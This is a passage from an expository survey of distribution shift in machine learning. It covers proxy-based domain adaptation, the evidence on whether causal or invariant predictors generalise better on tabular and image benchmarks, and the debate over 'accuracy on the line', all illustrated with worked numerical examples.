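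*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) combines proxies with unlabelled data from the new environment. The method uses several training environments to estimate a bridge function h(X, P), whose mean given X equals the mean of Y given X in every environment. In the example, the mean of P given X is (X + m)/2, and the mean of Y given X is 1.5X + m/2. If two hospitals have different values of m, h = X + P is the only linear function that fits both. With only one hospital, where m = 0, every αX + βP with α + β/2 = 1.5 would fit.

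In a new hospital, the doctor regresses P on X, which requires no outcome data, and adds X to the fitted value. The sum is the best predictor from X in both cases, equal to 1.5X + m/2 in the poorer district and 1.5X − c/2 after the leak. The score distinguishes the two cases because a leak raises exposure without raising deprivation.

Tsai and colleagues assume that the covariates, the proxy and the target keep the same joint distribution given H, so their theorem doesn't cover the leak, even though their method handles it here. If H has k categories, they require at least k training environments and k categories of the proxy, along with conditions on how these differ. If H is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough in general. For example, suppose H is an angle u with density proportional to 1 + cos(ru) in environment r. A candidate bridge function whose error at u is cos((m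 + 1)u) has a mean error of zero in the first m environments but 1/2 in environment m + 1. Even so, the method worked in experiments with a continuous hidden variable and only two training environments.

Real proxies may not distinguish all values of the hidden cause. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inspector who grades drone manufacturers but cannot tell some levels of quality apart. The paper groups hidden values that produce the same distribution of grades and proves that the best predictor is still identifiable if the training environments mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. The proof also requires the groups to capture the differences that matter for the target. If two levels of quality get the same grades but lead to different flight times, a change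 in their relative frequency cannot be detected from the grades.

*Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) instead presents a method that estimates how common each value of the hidden confounder is in the new environment and reweights the predictions accordingly. Reddy and colleagues point out that this works only if the training data covered every value that occurs in the new environment.

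### Parents measured with error

Measurement error can turn an observed parent into a hidden one. Suppose Y := 2X1 + NY, where X1 is true exposure, and the hospital records exposure as R := X1 + ζ. True exposure is then a hidden confounder of R and Y. If X1, NY and the recording error ζ are independent with variance 1, regressing Y on R gives a slope of 1 instead of 2, with risk 3. If the variance of X1 rises to 4, the best slope becomes 1.6, so {R} is not invariant even though nobody has intervened on Y.

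*Causal Dantzig* (2017) uses an invariance that survives this error as long as the distribution of ζ stays the same. In the example,

E[R(Y − bR)] = (2 − b)E[X1²] − b,

which is equal in two environments with different exposure only if b = 2. This recovers the causal coefficient, but whether 2R is a good predictor depends again on the source of the shift. If true exposure rises by d, the risk of 2R stays at 5 and that of R becomes 3 + d². If the recording instrument reads e too high, the risks are 5 + 4e² and 3 + e².

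### A change to the target's own mechanism

If a vaccine makes exposure harmless in the original small model, so that Y := NY, the causal predictor X1 has risk 2, twice the risk of always predicting 0. The all-features predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has risk 0.75, because the laboratory reading X2 still reflects each patient's severity, whatever its cause.

An effect of the target can also reveal such changes when outcomes are not observed. With the scan X3 := Y + N3, a new strain that raises severity by d raises the means of both the scan and the reading by d. If the laboratory instrument also reads c too high, the mean of the reading rises by d + c. The doctor can then use unlabelled patients to recover d from the rise in the scan and c from the difference between the two rises, provided nobody has adjusted the scan.

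*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) develops this idea into a method called conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM). CIRM first finds a combination of covariates whose relation to the target is stable across the training environments, and uses it as a stand-in for the target. It then removes the part of the other covariates that this stand-in explains, and restricts the predictor so that what remains has the same mean in training and in the new environment. The paper's theory concerns covariates that are effects of the target. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) describes the general problem, where the covariates include both causes and effects of the target, as still open.

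### What a few new observations can repair

Outcome data from the new environment helps no matter what caused the shift. In the poverty example, shifting any mean changes only the constant of the best linear predictor, and the slope stays at 1.5. A doctor who measures the severity of n new patients can estimate the constant as their mean of Y − 1.5X, which gives a risk of 1.5 + 1.5/n. The table compares this with the other approaches when one quantity shifts by 2.

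| Predictor | Mean of H | X | Proxy P | Y directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor X | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5X | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.5X + x̄/2, using unlabelled X | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Bridge function, using unlabelled X and P | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.5X plus a constant from 10 outcomes | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The rows that use unlabelled data apply when there are enough patients to make sampling error negligible. If the variance of H changes too, we also have to re-estimate the slope, which requires more outcomes.

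Changes in the relation between covariates and target seem common in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of training and test environments where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of them, more than half of the fall came from different outcomes for people or events with similar covariates, and the rest came from a different mix of covariates. They suspect that missing variables explain the different outcomes, though a change in how the target is generated would look the same in the data.

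A model trained in California to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency, a variable the model had lacked, reduced the loss to 2.1 points. The same covariate made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so the right variable to collect depends on where the model will be used.

Liu and colleagues also added labelled data on 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data. Choosing these people from the groups where the two places differed most, such as graduates in business and education jobs, helped more than choosing them at random. But finding those groups already required some labelled data from Puerto Rico.

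Even smaller samples can help. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 pairs of US states. They wrote each person's record as text, converted it to numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on the result. Further training on 32 labelled people from the new state improved performance in predicting public health insurance coverage by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst shifts. With 64 labelled people, using 32 to choose the settings and 32 for further training worked clearly better on two of the three datasets than using all 64 to choose the settings.

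## Do causal and invariant predictors do better on real data?

Reddy and colleagues took their groups of causal and non-causal covariates from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which tests whether predictors that use only causes of the target do better in new environments. Nastl and Hardt examined 16 tasks and found none where these predictors did better.

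### Sixteen prediction tasks

Each task is to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed, has a high income, votes or dies in hospital. Each dataset covers several environments. For income, the environments are regions of the United States, and the test environment is New England. For unemployment, they are levels of education, and the test environment is people without a high-school diploma.

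Nobody has a reliable causal graph for such data, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the covariates using published research, information from government agencies and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a covariate causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal group contains all of these, plus covariates that the target may also affect and covariates that plausibly but not certainly affect the target. A covariate is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that it affects the target.

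For diabetes, the causal covariates include sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have a reason to change their habits and insulin treatment can increase their weight. High blood pressure, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal. The environments are racial groups.

| Task | All covariates | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal | Accuracy in the new environment |
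|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 | About 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 | About 60% to 80% |

The last column gives the approximate range across the groups of covariates and a predictor that always gives the more common answer. For diabetes the range is about one percentage point, so that task barely separates good predictors from bad ones. The income task separates them much better.

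Nastl and Hardt trained models on each group of covariates, using ensembles of decision trees, neural networks, distributionally robust methods and causal methods. They tuned each method over 50 trials, judging settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They then compared the best results for each group of covariates across all methods. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

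### All covariates against the causes

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every covariate had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training and the new environments. The predictors that used only causal covariates never did significantly better, though they may not always have done significantly worse. In seven tasks, they essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

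The causal predictors also lost significantly more accuracy in the new environment than the all-features predictors did in seven tasks. They lost less accuracy only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common answer for everyone.

The causal group is easy to beat because "causal" is defined so strictly. For hospital mortality, the group contains 5 of 7,491 covariates, so it almost certainly omits parents of the target. The arguably causal group, with 1,445 covariates, is a fairer test of the theory. It did better than the causal group but no better than all covariates. In 15 of the 16 tasks, its loss of accuracy in the new environment was indistinguishable from the loss with all covariates.

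Five tasks had anti-causal covariates. Predictors using only these covariates did no better in training than the constant answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding the anti-causal covariates to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Part of the reason may be that a covariate affects accuracy only when it changes the predicted answer. Suppose one person in ten has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. If one covariate triples the odds and another quadruples them, neither alone makes the condition more likely than not. If the two are independent given the target, together they raise the odds to 12 to 9, which changes the prediction to having the condition.

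Eight tasks had the multiple training environments that invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and three related methods need. These methods did not improve on standard methods trained on the arguably causal covariates in any of the eight tasks. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the five methods may have found a similar set of causes, or may have had little predictive power.

Algorithms that search for causes did not help. Invariant causal prediction selected at least one parent in only one of six tasks. PC and FCI, two older algorithms that infer graphs from independences in the data, were run on 14 tasks; PC selected at least one parent in 4 of them and FCI in 1. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, but weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

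To check whether labelling mistakes could explain the results, Nastl and Hardt removed or added single covariates and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost no subset did significantly better than the full set of covariates. The exceptions came from one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and the successful random subsets all lacked the covariate for the skill tested, such as rounding. That covariate is clearly a cause of the answer, but schools may differ in how well they teach the same skill, in which case its effect wouldn't carry over from one school to another.

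### What the authors conclude

Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions probably fail in this kind of tabular data, and that proponents of causal methods now have to produce real datasets where the methods succeed. In their simulations, as in the small model, the causal covariates were best only after a strong shift.

They also suggest why using every covariate might work so well. They argue that if all environments are reweightings of one another with positive weights, the best classifier in one environment is the best in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates (covariate shift), but not in general. In the small model, shifting X2 by c is a positive reweighting because Gaussian densities are positive everywhere, yet it changes the best rule for deciding whether severity is above zero from X1 + X2 >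 0 to X1 + X2 > c. The explanation also fits poorly with the WhyShift results, where different outcomes for similar people accounted for most of the large accuracy losses.

### A reply from the causal side

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where using every covariate had the largest advantage: income, public health insurance and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each covariate's relation to the target differs between environments. Several covariates labeled causal had some of the largest differences, including race and place of birth for income, and age for public health insurance. Many non-causal covariates had almost none. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels are wrong or that there are hidden confounders. They find it unsurprising that predictors with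 access to stable non-causal covariates did better.

They illustrate this with simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal covariate, r contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, regression on all covariates does better in the test. If s changes to −1, regression on x alone does better.

With a single r, coefficients of 1 and independent variables of variance 1, the risk is 1 + (1 − s)² for the predictor x + r and 1 + s² for x. These risks are 1 and 2 at s = 1, and 5 and 2 at s = −1. Using r is better as long as s is above 1/2, so leaving r out helps only once its relation to the target has lost more than half its strength. But the simulation shows nothing specific about causes, because the result depends only on the relation being unstable. If we read the equation as a structural one, r is itself a cause of y, and its effect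 changes sign.

The plots are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show one covariate at a time, while the theory concerns all parents jointly. Suppose the target is the sum of two causes and noise, and both causes have variance 1. If the causes are uncorrelated in one region and have correlation 0.5 in another, the slope of the target on either cause alone is 1 in the first region and 1.5 in the second, although the target's equation is the same in both. So the slopes could differ even if the labels are right and there are no hidden confounders. The mechanism could also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California.

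The reply shows that the results are compatible with causal theory, but Nastl and Hardt had already said so. It gives less support to the practical advice to predict from causes. Machlanski and colleagues criticise the original study for not checking whether each covariate was stable before including it. However, the plots compare training with test environments, and someone choosing covariates before deployment has no data from the test environments. They could compare the training environments with one another, but invariant causal prediction does that, and it returned nothing in five of the six tasks.

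### Photographs and other images

Early results on images were similarly disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets. They ran nine methods under the same conditions and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results on all seven datasets. The published version extended the comparison to fourteen methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most of the earlier gains had come from inconsistent evaluation.

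Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This matters especially for invariant methods, because the well-known result of invariant risk minimisation on Coloured MNIST relied on settings chosen with test data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that information about the test environment can still leak into later comparisons, through both pretraining and the choice of settings.

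Later results on natural images are mostly similar. WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from real applications, such as satellite images and tissue slides from different hospitals. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that most specialised methods, including invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, do about as well as ordinary training on WILDS. The paper's own causally motivated method did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets tested, but after DomainBed, such gains need independent confirmation.

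Results differ on datasets with a deliberately misleading feature. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) improved on ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Coloured MNIST, while most of the competing methods did poorly. The method also used a few unlabelled examples from the new environment, so invariance alone does not explain the gains.

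The amount of training data matters too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports these accuracies in the new environment for a version of Coloured MNIST:

| Training images | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) | Ordinary training on grey images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| 2,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

With 500 images, IRM's advantage is about as large as the variation between training runs, and with 2,000 it shrinks to one point. The paper suggests that methods like IRM are better suited to datasets with one simple, strongly shifting shortcut, such as colour, than to those in DomainBed, where the shifts are subtle and many-sided.

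### When a dataset can reveal a shortcut

*Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and co-authors, 2021) finds that, for many models and several shifts, including shifts in satellite and wildlife images, accuracy in the new environment rises with accuracy in the training environment. When both accuracies are transformed with the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, the models lie close to a straight line with a positive slope. If this holds generally, the best way to do well in a new environment is to do well in training, which seems to make specialised methods unnecessary.

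Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that the datasets are at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified if its test environment contains no shift that harms models relying on unstable correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that relied on such a correlation to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis. The model used the tube as a cue, so it could miss patients who still needed a diagnosis.

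*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, gives the condition for a useful test. In the new environment, the non-causal correlations must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to their noise. A simplified version of the X-ray example shows how weak they must be. Let Y be 1 for a collapsed lung and −1 for a healthy one, with equal probability. The appearance of the lung is L := Y + noise and the evidence of a tube is T := mY + noise, where the noise has variance 1 in L and variance v in T. In training, m = v = 1, and the best classifier predicts a collapsed lung if L + T > 0. A classifier that uses only L is right 84.1% of the time in every environment.

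| New environment | m | v | Accuracy using L and T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 1 | 92.1 |
| Weaker relation | 0.6 | 1 | 87.1 |
| No relation | 0 | 1 | 76.0 |
| Reversed relation | −1 | 1 | 50.0 |
| Same relation, much more noise | 1 | 8 | 74.8 |

Using the tube does harm when 1 + m < √(1 + v). With v = 1, the relation has to lose more than about 59% of its strength before that happens. In a dataset where it loses 40%, the unstable correlation has really shifted, but a classifier that uses the shortcut still does better than one that ignores it.

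Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their condition holds. They examined leading datasets, including those in DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend using the few that were suitable for testing robustness to unstable correlations.

A high correlation between the two accuracies does not prove that a dataset is harmless, however, because models also differ in general quality. Take the environment with m = 0 and add two poorer classifiers, whose scores contain extra noise of variance 10. The four classifiers then have these accuracies:

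| Classifier | Training (%) | New environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| L and T | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| L, with extra noise | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| L and T, with extra noise | 71.8 | 61.4 |

The transformed accuracies have a correlation of 0.73, even though the tube is useless in the new environment and relying on it makes both the good and the poor classifier worse. The correlation is loose, but someone who plotted many models might well mistake it for a reassuring trend. Whether a dataset passes the test depends partly on which models are plotted.

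### Patients for whom better models do worse

A positive trend can also hide groups of examples with the opposite trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to find such groups. They trained up to 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for the subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in the training environment. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

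| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| Objects, four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| Objects, four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

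For chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over all test images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. This is the only dataset where the subset exceeds half of the test set. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, so OODSelect does not simply find hard images. The result also held when the search used one family of neural networks and the final test used another, though the correlations changed in strength.

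In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of patients have certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. The share of images without any finding is almost the same in both, so a difference in how often each answer occurs does not explain the reversal.

Average accuracy on a subset of patients can hide differences within it, just as average accuracy on the full test set can. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. That is true of their average accuracy over those patients, but the models may not do worse on most of them. Suppose a better model gains half a percentage point on 50,000 images and loses ten points on another 5,000. It gets 250 more images right in the first group and 500 fewer in the second,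 so its accuracy on all 55,000 falls, although it does better on the group that contains most of them.

Wrong labels, as well as shortcuts, could cause the negative correlation. On mislabelled images, a model that guesses agrees with the label half the time, while a model that is right about 90% of patients agrees with it only 10% of the time, so better models score worse. Wrong labels could hardly account for all 55,000 X-rays, but a smaller number of mislabelled X-rays could contribute to the correlation. The final test used new models but the same images, so it does not show that doctors could recognise the affected patients in advance.

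Vision-language models without further training on these datasets did not show the reversal, and their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of robustness, because these models had either trained on neither environment or already seen both in pretraining.

### Rare in practice, or missing from the benchmarks?

One can read these results as evidence that harmful shifts are rare. The tabular tasks and WILDS split data in ways that occur in real applications, such as by region or hospital, and ordinary training usually does well on them. Someone who moves a model between hospitals and knows nothing else about the shift has good reason to start with every available covariate.

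The other reading is that researchers have mostly collected datasets without such shifts. Ordinary training can fail badly on Waterbirds and similar datasets, but their designers put the shift in, so these results cannot show how often it occurs elsewhere. The recommendation to prefer datasets without accuracy on the line also selects cases where shortcuts do harm, which is right for comparing methods but useless for estimating how common those cases are.

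Both readings seem partly right. The first has more support for ordinary changes of place or population, but much less where people respond to the predictor, like the insurance customers who choose a car's colour to lower their premium. A benchmark made of past data cannot contain reactions to a model that nobody had deployed.

Even for ordinary shifts, 16 tasks are few. Causal covariates did better in none of them, but even if the tasks were a random sample of all applications, that result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with causal covariates doing better in up to 17% of applications. The tasks are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

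### Average accuracy and the worst case

A worst-case guarantee covers every environment in a stated set, but a benchmark tests only a few. Suppose the doctor in the small model tries both predictors in three new hospitals, where the laboratory readings are off by 0.5, 1 and 1. The average risk is 0.69 for the all-features predictor and 1 for the causal one. This doesn't contradict the theorem that the causal predictor is minimax over unlimited shifts. In a fourth hospital where the reading is off by 5, the all-features predictor would have a risk of 6.75, which would raise its average to 2.2. Even if the causal predictor had the lower risk in all four hospitals, that wouldn't confirm the guarantee, since the equation for severity might be different in a fifth.

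*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses Coloured MNIST to show that one extra environment can determine whether the same methods look robust. The methods tested had high accuracy in two environments but did badly in the third, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. When the experimenters added a fourth environment in which colour mostly agreed with the label, the worst accuracy stayed far from the median. When the fourth environment had the reversed relation instead, the two were much closer.

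Data can refute the assumptions behind a guarantee, but accuracy is a poor test of them. With squared error and additive noise, the causal predictor should have the same risk in every environment, so a clearly higher risk in one of them means that an assumption has failed. Accuracy can fall even when no assumption has failed and the causal relation is unchanged. Suppose the target is 1 with probability 0.9 for people with a certain risk factor, and with probability 0.5 for everyone else. The best classifier is right 70% of the time if half the population has the risk factor, but only 54% of the time if a tenth does. Shifts like this could explain part of the accuracy loss that Nastl and Hardt measured for causal predictors.

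A sharper test requires knowing what changed. In the light-tunnel and gene-expression studies, experimenters chose the interventions, and the ranking of the predictors largely agreed with the theory. Events outside experiments can sometimes serve the same purpose. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for datasets that span an event such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt point to predicting hospital deaths before and after a hospital replaces its clinical information system, which can change the records without changing the patients' illnesses. An analyst could then say in advance which relations should stop holding and which predictor should do better.
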